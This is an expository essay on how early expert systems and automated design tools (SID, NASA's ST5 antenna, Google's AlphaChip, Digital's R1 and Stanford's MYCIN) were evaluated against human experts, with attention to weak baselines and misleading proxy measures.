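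Designers drew the processor as registers, adders and other functional blocks, without choosing individual gates. SID translated the drawing into the cells available on the processor's 77 custom chips. To write its rules, knowledge engineers had to break down steps that designers took without thinking. One rule replaces a three-input OR gate and the two-input AND gates that feed it with a single equivalent cell, and connects the most time-critical signal to the cell's fastest input.

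SID found the urgent signals by repeatedly recalculating a number called the timing debt. If a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to arrive and takes 1,040, its debt is 40 picoseconds. Moving it to an input that is 60 picoseconds faster turns the debt into 20 picoseconds of slack. Designers could do the same calculations, but they often relied on experience or trial and error because adding up the delays on every alternative path took too long.

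Hooper and Eck report that SID generated about 93 percent of the gate-level design. They warn that this figure overstates its share of the work, since many blocks in the designers' drawings were already close to finished gates. They prefer to compare file sizes. The synthesised design was 4.3 times as large as the designers' version, so they credit the designers with 23 percent of the logic design and SID with 77 percent. File size is also a crude measure of work, because deciding what the processor should do takes more thought per line than expanding the design into gates.

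Neither percentage measures the quality of the gates. The paper directly compares quality only once, for an adder. Wider adders tend to be slower because a carry from the lowest digits has further to travel to reach the highest. SID's 64-bit adder took 3.2 nanoseconds. The best hand-designed adder took 3.3 nanoseconds and handled only 59 bits, and the designers estimated that a 64-bit version would take 3.7. If the estimate was right, SID's adder took about 14 percent less time than a 64-bit manual version would have, but nobody seems to have built one.

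An ordinary algorithm, rather than designers' rules, generated the carry logic in SID's adder. SID's optimisation rules at first made the adder worse by merging gates without accounting for signal delay, and the team needed a few weeks to correct them. More work on cell selection, signal loads and power settings brought the adder's delay down to 3.2 nanoseconds.

A program could beat each of the people who contributed to it by combining what they know. Suppose a circuit takes 3.8 nanoseconds. One designer knows how to shorten the carry path, which saves 0.3, and another knows how to relieve an overloaded signal, which saves 0.2. Their designs would take 3.5 and 3.6 nanoseconds, while a program with both tricks might reach 3.3, unless the tricks interfered with each other, as the merging rules did. Hooper and Eck describe this kind of pooling, in which a rule that came too late for the designer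 who suggested it usually helped others later.

The program could also use a trick everywhere. It applied rules nearly 384,000 times across the 77 chips, including 85,000 times to improve timing by adjusting loads and logic. A group of about 15 rules for rearranging and strengthening signals cut path delays by 10 percent on all the chips, even in the 7 percent of the logic for which designers had picked the cells themselves. Designers with the same pooled tricks and unlimited patience might have done as well. The baseline in the adder comparison was the best manual design so far, which is much easier to beat than what such a group might produce.

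Hooper and Eck's comparison of errors seems to favour SID much more strongly, but it compares two different jobs. Simulation found about 500 bugs introduced by designers and 13 from synthesis, and an early hardware version of the computer revealed 41 more. From these counts and the 23/77 split, they calculated one bug per 200 gates designed by hand and one per 20,000 synthesised gates. The designers were working out what the logic should do, which is much more error-prone than translating their answer into gates, as SID did. A better baseline would be the errors people made when turning drawings into gates for earlier computers, which the paper doesn't give.

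SID had weaknesses that a comparison of delays would not show. It used worst-case delays for each gate, so it often detected timing problems that didn't exist, then duplicated logic and raised the chip's power to fix them. When designers had set no time limit for a path, SID treated the path's speed as unimportant and often made it too slow. Some designers never tried the program, and others went back to manual methods when they hit early problems or deadlines. Most kept using it until the results were acceptable.

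### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three small satellites. The contractor for their antennas designed a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, compared this human design with antennas they produced by artificial evolution.

The method suits antennas because a simulator can calculate how bends in a wire will affect each other and interact with the spacecraft, which people find hard to predict. The engineers choose the basic form, here a bent wire. Each candidate is a short list of instructions for building it, such as "go forward 1 cm, turn 40 degrees, go forward 2 cm". The search then runs like the genetic algorithm that designed power lines in Alberta, with a simulator scoring each antenna. It makes new candidates by mixing the instructions of good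 ones or changing a number, such as 40 degrees to 55.

Much depends on the score. A simple one would add up the shortfalls in signal strength, or gain, over the directions that matter:

penalty = Σ max(0, required gain − simulated gain)

Suppose the antenna needs a gain of 0 decibels in each of three directions. One candidate achieves 2, 1 and −3 decibels, for a penalty of 3. Another achieves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, for a penalty of 0.5. The second candidate survives, although it is weaker in two of the three directions. The two candidates would tie if the score averaged their gains.

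The ST5 team used two evolutionary algorithms with different ways of describing and scoring an antenna, and built the best design from each. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the mission's requirements changed while these antennas were in flight tests. The team made small changes to the algorithms and evolved new designs. The satellites launched on March 22, 2006.

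Hornby, Lohn and Linden later described the work in a journal article, *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011). Each satellite had room for two antennas. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, the team measured an efficiency of 38 percent with two of the contractor's antennas, 93 percent with two evolved antennas and 80 percent with one of each. They estimated that designing and making the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's.

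The antenna comparison is better evidence than Westinghouse or Digital offered. The baseline was a real product, designed by a contractor hired to make it work, and both antennas were physically measured. But the comparison covers only one contractor's design, and the people who evolved the rival antenna reported the result. The contractor was also designing to a specification, and may have had no reason to raise efficiency beyond a certain point.

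The antenna won a gold medal in 2004 in an annual competition for "human-competitive" results from evolutionary computation. John Koza, a pioneer of evolving computer programs, and colleagues had drawn up eight criteria for the term, and a result needs to meet only one:

- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science.
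- It equals or beats an entry in a database of results kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem for which people have found better and better solutions.
- It equals or beats a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of discovery.
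- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins, or at least holds its own, in a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

These criteria are easier to meet than the phrase suggests. A program qualifies if it reinvents a patented circuit from the 1930s, even if every engineer now knows a better one, and the criterion about difficulty requires no comparison with human work. Entrants argue their own case to the judges, as Lohn, Hornby and Linden did in a statement filed two years before the antenna's launch. The measurements of the antenna against the contractor's helix are a stronger reason to be impressed than the medal.

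### Google's chip layouts

A modern chip contains macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays, along with hundreds of thousands or millions of much smaller standard cells. Designers usually place the macros first, and their positions affect the chip's speed, power and cost. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google introduced a program that places macros in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and published it in *Nature* the next year. Google now calls it AlphaChip.

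Reinforcement learning means learning by trial from a numerical reward. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. When all the macros are down, another routine places clusters of standard cells, and the program calculates a proxy cost:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A lower cost brings a higher reward. The three terms are estimates, because finishing the chip's wiring and measuring the real result after every trial would take far too long. The program can also train on other chip blocks beforehand. On one open-source processor, the pre-trained program took 6 hours to roughly match the result that a version without pre-training reached in 48 hours.

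The human baseline came from a production team that had spent several weeks improving its layouts with feedback from a commercial tool. In *Nature*, the Google researchers wrote that their program produced layouts as good or better on all key metrics in under six hours. They also reported that it beat RePlAce, a leading academic program, and simulated annealing, an old, general optimisation method.

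Simulated annealing starts with any layout and tries random moves. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a move that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the run. A move that worsens the score by 0.005 is accepted 37 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.005, but less than 1 percent of the time at 0.001. The program can therefore escape from a poor arrangement early in the run and settle on a layout later.

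Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that Google's program lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Markov relied on two studies, one by another team at Google and one by a group at the University of California, San Diego. That group included Andrew Kahng, who had written an approving commentary for *Nature* in 2021. *Nature* withdrew the commentary in 2023 and added a warning to the Google paper (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). Goldie and Mirhoseini responded that Google had manufactured chips with the layouts, and that very few papers can offer such validation.

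In September 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum. Two months later, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) attacked both studies. It said that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the internal study, and that a Google committee had found that the study's experiments did not support its claims. It made more specific complaints about the San Diego study. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reran the experiments to address these complaints and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have revised to cover events up to November 2025.

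| Objection | First San Diego study | Updated study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pre-training | none | Google's own model, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Too few processes collecting experience | 26 | 256 (Google used 512) |
| Too few graphics processors | 8 | 8 (Google used 16) |
| Training stopped too early | 200 iterations | up to 400 |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7-nanometre cases added |

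Cheng and colleagues kept eight graphics processors because Google's researchers had recommended a setup of that size. To check their installation, they ran AlphaChip on the only test case Google has released. Their proxy cost was slightly better than that of Google's reference run, 0.761 against 0.787, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain their results.

AlphaChip still did poorly in the new results. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and AlphaChip, with or without pre-training, had the lowest in the other three. Annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine, though AlphaChip did better on timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements of the chip in five of the six cases with the largest designs. The experts took less than 12 hours per design. On one large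 design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used 900, and a commercial tool from Cadence used fewer than 3.

These results don't settle whether AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on Google's chips, because the test cases were public designs and the experts came from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego itself. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind trial in May 2020 on 20 blocks of Google's TPU, its processor for AI. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts on their final quality, and seven specialists reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then two commercial tools. It beat the commercial tools by 13 blocks to 4 and 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The trial was well designed, but Google hasn't published the layouts or the exact score against the experts, and says licences prevent a public comparison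 with the commercial tools.

Google's use of the layouts is also evidence of their quality. AlphaChip supplied 10 blocks for one TPU generation, then 15, then 25. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the program, even after it was ahead on the metrics. Google would be foolish to put inferior layouts in such expensive chips to protect a paper, so the layouts were probably at least as good as the alternatives its engineers had. But reinforcement learning may not have been the reason, since a good annealing program with the same computing budget might have done as well.

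Many of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and in late 2025 founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), investors have valued it at $4 billion, and Google has used AlphaChip in four generations of TPU. The founders also describe a ring-shaped layout that surprised engineers but turned out to work better. The argument remains unsettled, though Google could settle it by running the public benchmarks itself, as another critic, Patrick Madden, points out in Communications of the ACM.

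Outside Google, other researchers still treat expert-level placement as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trials, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts. Markov still sees benefits from AI in chip design. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, he says that some of the biggest gains come from more mundane tasks, such as turning informal specifications into a form that design tools can use.

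### Weak baselines and partial measures

In 2021 the Google researchers compared their program, AlphaChip, with annealing, and AlphaChip did better. The San Diego group's annealing program had more kinds of move and better starting layouts, ideas it took from the internal Google study. The updated version runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26 percent compared with the group's earlier annealing, using a quarter of the processors. On Google's released test case, annealing now scores 0.750 and AlphaChip 0.761, where lower is better, a difference of less than 2 percent.

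Developers of a new method know it best and have little reason to spend months improving its rival, so baselines tend to be weak even when everyone is honest. Critics have the opposite incentive, and Goldie and colleagues accuse the San Diego group of running a weakened version of AlphaChip. Human baselines tend to be weak too, because an engineer who doesn't know which measure will decide the contest, or who has other work to finish, will lose to a program that optimises only that measure.

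The measure can mislead even more than the baseline. Cheng and colleagues finished wiring each layout with a commercial tool, which let them compare the proxy cost with the properties that matter in a real chip. These are four of their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor. Lower is better in every column, and "total delay" is the sum of how late signals arrive on all paths that miss their deadline.

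| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire length | Power | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns |

Annealing ranks first on proxy cost and the human expert last, but the order is exactly reversed on total delay. Wire length contributes only 0.054 to the expert's proxy cost of 1.263, and nearly all the rest is a penalty for density and congestion. Yet the expert's crowded layouts for the large designs could be wired about as cleanly as AlphaChip's, so the wiring problems that the penalty is meant to prevent hardly arose. In a separate test on 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, the rank correlation between proxy cost and total delay was only 0.09, where 1 means complete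 agreement and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.40 for wire length. These results undermine annealing's wins on proxy cost as much as AlphaChip's.

Even a sound comparison, like the ST5 team's measurements on a mock-up, supports a claim only about the designs compared. A broader claim requires more cases and the strongest competing designs available.

A fair comparison also needs more than one run of the program, since luck affects many search methods. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the smaller processor. The total delay of its layouts ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds and averaged 160, compared with 82 for the human expert's layout. Only one of the nine runs beat the expert, but a developer who published only that run could truthfully report that the machine had won.

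## Expert panels: how R1 and MYCIN were tested

A prescription or a plan for assembling a computer is harder to score than a circuit's delay, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. Several answers may be acceptable, and only specialists can say which. Builders of expert systems therefore often asked specialists to check their programs' work, as Digital did with R1 in 1979. A Stanford group did the same with MYCIN and took more care to hide which answers came from the program.

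### R1's task

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 included about 90 components, such as cabinets, disk drives and cables. Technical editors in Digital's plants checked each order for missing parts, worked out where each part would go, and gave their diagrams to the technicians who assembled the machines. The company had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional software.

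John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to configure Digital's VAX computers. In the technical report *R1*, McDermott (1980) says that Digital supported 420 components for the VAX. A configurer needed to know roughly eight properties of each, such as its voltage, or over 3,300 facts in all. R1 kept these facts in a database. The constraints on combining the components were harder to collect because many of them had never been written down.

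Tape drives are a fairly simple example. Some were "masters" and others were "slaves", which needed a master to work. Each master could serve up to seven slaves, so an order for one master and nine slaves broke the rules. Adding a part called a formatter to one of the slaves turned it into a master, which gave a valid order of two masters and eight slaves.

### Ordinary rules and special cases

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon. It ran the same cycle as the bookshelf program described earlier, at about 0.15 seconds per cycle.

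One of R1's rules says, in plain words:

- IF the current subtask is assigning power supplies, AND a module sits at a known position in a cabinet, AND the cabinet has room for a power supply for that position, AND a power supply is available, THEN put the power supply in that space.

When an order has no power supplies left, a second rule adds one of the right voltage and frequency. A third rule applies when the module is a unibus adaptor, which connects the processor to the unibus, a channel shared by many kinds of peripheral device. The adaptor also needs a regulator, so the rule installs both. When the first and third rules both match, OPS4 selects the more specific one.

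The first condition in the rule names a subtask, which McDermott calls a context. R1 had 84 contexts, each with about eight rules. The contexts were grouped into six main stages: checking the order, filling the processor's cabinets, filling the unibus cabinets, assigning connection panels, laying out the floor and choosing cables. When no other rule in a context matched, a general rule closed it and R1 moved on.

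By 1980 R1 had 772 rules, but only 480 of them held knowledge about configuration. The others did jobs like counting parts and printing the results.

### Why R1 rarely had to backtrack

Most expert systems of the time proposed possible answers and tested them. R1 built a single configuration and almost never undid a step, using a method McDermott calls Match. Match works only if the program always has enough information to make its next decision correctly, and if the decisions can be ordered so that each one affects only those still open. For example, a cable's length depends on where the devices stand, but not the reverse, so R1 chose cables last. A person who chose them first might have to choose again after moving a cabinet.

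Human configurers, especially novices, had to redo work. They tended to assume an order was complete and to deal with a missing part only when they came across it, which could upset earlier decisions. R1 spent its entire first stage, which had 196 rules, looking for such problems.

McDermott (1981) estimated in *The Formative Years* that a configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A program that tried every sequence would have to try 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. R1 normally followed a single sequence, which took about two and a half minutes of computer time.

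Match was not enough for one subtask, packing modules into the unibus cabinets. The modules go into racks called backplanes, preferably in an order based on their priority and speed. As an invented example, suppose each backplane has four slots and the modules, in their preferred order, need 3, 2, 1 and 2 slots. Packed that way, they need three backplanes, holding 3, 2 + 1, and 2. If the one-slot module moves forward one place, they need only two, holding 3 + 1 and 2 + 2.

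Real modules also had limits on power and panel space, so R1 couldn't always determine whether an order would fit until it had tried to place everything. It tried the preferred sequence if there seemed to be room, then allowed small departures from it, then larger ones, and finally added another box to the customer's order. The first attempt worked in 18 of 20 sample runs, and the other two needed three attempts each.

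### From 250 rules to 750

McDermott demonstrated the first version of R1 at Digital in April 1979. It had about 250 rules, had taken about three months to build, and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. An estimate of four or five more months' work became a commitment that, by the end of September, the program would configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly. He met the deadline a day and a half early.

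By then R1 had about 750 rules, about three times as many as the first version. McDermott said that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

The experts left out special cases unintentionally. They described their work as doing one thing unless some other condition held, but they were poor at listing those conditions on request, and they assured McDermott that they had mentioned everything relevant. Then R1 would configure an order incorrectly, and they would ask how it could have done that. Once they saw the mistake, the missing condition usually seemed obvious. McDermott would find the rule responsible and copy it with an extra condition, so that the original handled ordinary cases and the copy handled the exception. Often R1 also needed new rules to gather the information that the extra condition used.

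R1's knowledge depended heavily on which mistakes its builders had seen. If no test order raised a certain exception, they might never add a rule for it, even if every expert would have recognised the problem immediately.

### Fifty orders and six experts

In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether R1 was expert enough to replace human configurers. It gave the program the 50 most recent orders, so nobody could pick cases that suited the program. Six experts examined the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48.

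The experts found 12 mistakes. Ten concerned details that human configurers never worked out, so R1 was attempting more than the people it would replace. The experts were very impressed and thought that R1, even with its imperfect knowledge, would probably do a better job than people because people have lapses of attention. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980, and it became better known as XCON.

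The experts' reason is plausible, since a tired editor can forget to count the slave drives and a program won't, but Digital's test didn't measure this. McDermott reports no human configurers working through the same 50 orders, so there is no human error count to compare with R1's. Only two of R1's mistakes were at the level of detail at which people worked. R1 was far better than the technical editors if they would have made 20 mistakes of that kind, but about equal, though more thorough, if they would have made two.

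Even R1's own error rate is uncertain. After each batch, McDermott corrected the faulty rules, an engineer corrected the faulty component descriptions, and R1 ran the failed orders again with the next batch. R1 therefore changed slightly between the first ten orders and the last ten. In his 1980 report, McDermott also counted 12 faulty pieces of knowledge rather than 12 mistakes, and a single bad rule can spoil several orders. If each fault spoiled exactly one order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right at the first attempt, or 76 percent, just above what McDermott had promised for September. R1's success on the repeated orders shows only that the repairs fixed the problems the experts had found. It would help to know how many mistakes came in each batch, since a falling number would suggest that the repairs also helped with new orders.

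Fifty orders were also too few to test all of R1's knowledge. In the 20 sample runs McDermott analysed, about 31 percent of the rules were used on every order and 32 percent were never used. He suspected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused. Until R1 had processed that many, the least-tested rules were those for rare situations, where the experts' memories had been least reliable.

By April 1980, experts had examined over 300 more configurations and rejected only nine. But from May to December, the plants reported problems with about 40 percent of orders, although they sometimes blamed R1 for people's errors or when nothing was wrong. McDermott later thought that R1 had still been very inexperienced after the test because it had processed so few of the possible orders.

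Digital could also have had technical editors configure the 50 orders and shown the panel both sets of diagrams without names. But McDermott notes in a shorter conference paper, also titled *R1*, that R1 gave technicians far more detailed information than people did, so the experts would have recognised its work immediately. Preventing this would have meant removing the extra detail, which was one of R1's advantages.

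The experts who evaluated R1 knew that they were checking a program's work. It is hard to say whether this made them more lenient or more critical. Digital badly wanted a solution to its configuration problem, but McDermott also describes many people at the company who doubted that R1 would ever be of much use.

### MYCIN's blinded test

MYCIN, Stanford's program for advising doctors on infections, had about 450 rules and a list of 120 organisms that might be the cause. Its builders had already evaluated it twice on 15 cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), with judges who knew that the advice came from a computer. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the judges approved about 75 percent of the advice both times. The group was disappointed because it wanted 90 percent before using MYCIN on patients, but nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored. Some of the judges'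 comments were about computers in general. One wrote that you would have to see such a patient to judge how sick he was. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to a doctor working from the same notes.

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third evaluation, which used a different design and tested MYCIN on meningitis, at the stage when doctors must choose drugs before they know which organism caused the infection. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Eight people at Stanford then prescribed for each patient: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN, could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually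 received made a tenth set of prescriptions, alongside MYCIN's and those of the eight people.

The group put all the prescriptions into a standard format and a random order, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere who had published on meningitis. These evaluators didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program. They wrote down their own choice of treatment for each case and then rated each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. A later version of the paper, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gives these results, with the first two ratings counted together as acceptable:

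| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
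| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but this doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The student came last and the resident near the bottom, which suggests that the ratings did reflect expertise, although one faculty specialist scored lower than the resident.

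MYCIN looks safer than several doctors in the last column almost entirely because of one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. Five of the seven failures were in that case. Exactly five prescribers had any failures, so all five must have missed the tuberculosis, and the other two failures must both be the student's. No doctor missed a treatable organism in the other nine cases. MYCIN's builders thought that part of its strength was that it never forgot a rare disease. This result fits that explanation, but it is only one case.

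The doctors who had treated the patients also missed nothing and matched MYCIN's seven majority approvals, partly by prescribing more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN may have tended to prescribe too few. In all three cases where a majority did not approve its treatment, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these cases, four evaluators also chose penicillin alone, while the other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. In the other two, most evaluators preferred two drugs.

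Yu and colleagues wanted the ten MYCIN test cases to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case, and no more than three viral ones, because a random sample might have been too uniform to test anyone fully. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN group's 1984 book, is therefore wrong to call the cases "randomly selected". The selection was reasonable with so few cases, but it means we can't infer from the scores how often MYCIN would have matched specialists on the usual mix of patients.

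### How often the specialists agreed

The evaluators often disagreed. In a further analysis, the MYCIN group found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. That is not much better than the roughly 50 percent expected by chance, given that the table's figures add up to 428 acceptable ratings out of 800. More than half of the prescriptions had the approval of three, four or five of the eight evaluators, so neither side had a two-thirds majority.

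Disagreement of this kind pulls everyone's score towards the middle, and even an excellent doctor could hardly have reached 90 percent. MYCIN scored 65 percent, which seems low by itself but was higher than the five faculty specialists' average of 55.5 percent.

Thirty-seven of the 800 ratings were inconsistent because the evaluator had either rejected a treatment identical to his own or rated identical treatments differently. The group suspected that some evaluators were reacting to the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

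The same analysis also compared MYCIN, less favorably, with the evaluators themselves. An evaluator's own choice of treatment usually matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the other evaluators had in effect rated it too. Scored this way, the evaluators averaged about 70 percent, and half of them did better than the highest-scoring prescriber. They may have had some unfair help, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Still, the safest conclusion is that MYCIN chose drugs for these cases about as well as Stanford's specialists, and that some specialists elsewhere were probably better.

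Hiding the program's identity removes one kind of bias, and including human prescribers provides a baseline, but neither reveals problems that the panel's cases don't raise. The meningitis cases all came from real patients and had sensible summaries, so they didn't test how MYCIN handled nonsensical input. The computer scientist John McCarthy once mischievously told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it, though a doctor would have known at once that something was wrong.

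A panel also can't reveal errors that its members share. The MYCIN group openly accepted this, and counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when they were all wrong. The group had considered using patients' outcomes, but patients sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. Diagnosis is easier to check than treatment, since the true cause of an illness often becomes clear later.

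### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Seven years before the MYCIN paper, *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported a test of this kind on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The computer's diagnosis matched the one eventually confirmed in 279 cases (91.8 percent), while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6 percent). The patients were unselected, and the computer made its diagnoses while they were still under care, so the team couldn't adjust the program to fit known answers.

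The program used probabilities instead of rules. It started with how common each disease was, and multiplied this by how often patients with the disease had each of the new patient's symptoms and signs:

score = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 percent of patients have appendicitis and 70 percent have unexplained pain. Pain that moves to the lower right occurs in 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. One type of tenderness occurs in 70 percent and 20 percent. For a patient with both findings, appendicitis scores 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126, and unexplained pain scores 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 0.126 / 0.140, or 90 percent. The calculation assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If they tend to occur together in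 those patients, the program counts some of the evidence twice and its probabilities are too extreme.

In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tried two sources for the program's probabilities, the records of 600 earlier patients and the estimates of six clinicians. With the patient records, the program was not an expert system in the sense used here, because its knowledge came from counting cases, not from specialists.

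The Leeds doctors were a fairly strong baseline. Hasman's commentary on the trial notes that it took place in the professorial surgical unit of the city's General Infirmary. A 2015 paper, *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, reports that 40 to 73 percent of diagnoses of acute abdominal pain were correct in earlier research, and the senior clinicians in Leeds did better than that. The paper also notes that in most patients with such pain, doctors never find the cause and classify the pain as "nonspecific", so even a confirmed diagnosis sometimes means only that they found no specific cause.

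The computer also couldn't examine patients, so it depended on people to take the history, feel the abdomen and record what they found. The result therefore shows that the program combined the findings better than the senior clinicians did, at least in this hospital, but it doesn't show who was better at collecting them.

The trial continued until August 1972 and covered 552 patients. The clinicians' own diagnoses improved markedly while it ran, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. Afterwards the figures moved back towards their old levels. The human baseline therefore depended partly on the trial itself, perhaps because the doctors learned from the computer, or perhaps because they took more care when they knew their diagnoses were being scored.

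### Why MYCIN stayed out of hospitals

The group retired MYCIN's infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, before the meningitis results appeared in 1979. It had always intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did.

Using MYCIN took too long. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor had to type the answers, even when the information was already on another computer in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. It was easier to telephone a specialist. And since MYCIN covered only bacteraemia and meningitis, a doctor would seldom have had a reason to learn to use it.

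MYCIN also faced practical obstacles. It ran on expensive research computers that hospitals didn't have, and rewriting it for smaller machines would have been a large job of little scientific interest. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, while the group thought the methods still needed research. After the first three years, only the artificial intelligence side of the project received money. The doctors the group met every day worked in a teaching hospital with specialists nearby, and perhaps didn't want a program's help.

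The group later admitted that it had been naive to expect a program to spread just because it performed well on an important problem. MYCIN's methods did spread, though. In a commentary on the program, Wyatt credits its builders with prompting many other experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s by publishing what they had learned and sharing EMYCIN, a version of the program without the medical knowledge.

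R1 had a weaker test than MYCIN but went into regular use within weeks. Digital already had the information R1 needed in its customers' orders. The company also employed people to check R1's diagrams before anyone built the machine, so at first a mistake by R1 took up some of an editor's time, while a mistake by MYCIN could endanger a patient.

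## Systems in daily use: computer configuration and elevator design

When Digital began using R1 in January 1980, the technical editor who had configured VAX-11/780 orders by hand became the program's "supervisor". The supervisor checked every diagram, gave the correct ones to the technicians and reported the rest. An engineer then corrected faulty component descriptions, and McDermott corrected faulty rules on monthly visits. Over the next year Digital learned things about R1, many of them unfavorable, that six experts could not have found out from 50 orders.

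### Problem forms on 40 percent of orders

As R1 spread to more plants, Digital introduced a standard form for reporting R1's mistakes. The earlier figure of problems with about 40 percent of orders from May to December 1980 comes from these forms. McDermott reports that after the 1979 test, people at Digital had expected the program to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long, and that many were disturbed.

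The engineer who maintained the component descriptions investigated each form. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong component description in the database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the data that people had entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the form, when R1 had made no mistake.

If the split was exactly even and each of these orders had one form with one cause, each class accounts for 8 percent of all orders. R1's success rate then depends on which classes count as R1's failures.

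| What counts as a failure | Orders that failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any form | 40% | 60% |
| Any form about a real problem | 32% | 68% |
| Only faults in R1's rules and database | 24% | 76% |

The second row matters to the technician who has to build the computer, since a machine with the wrong cables doesn't work even if the error was in the order. The third row is a fairer measure of R1's knowledge, and it matches the rough estimate of 76 percent for R1's first attempts in the formal test. So the test may have predicted R1's performance quite well, and the mistake may have been to expect 90 percent so soon.

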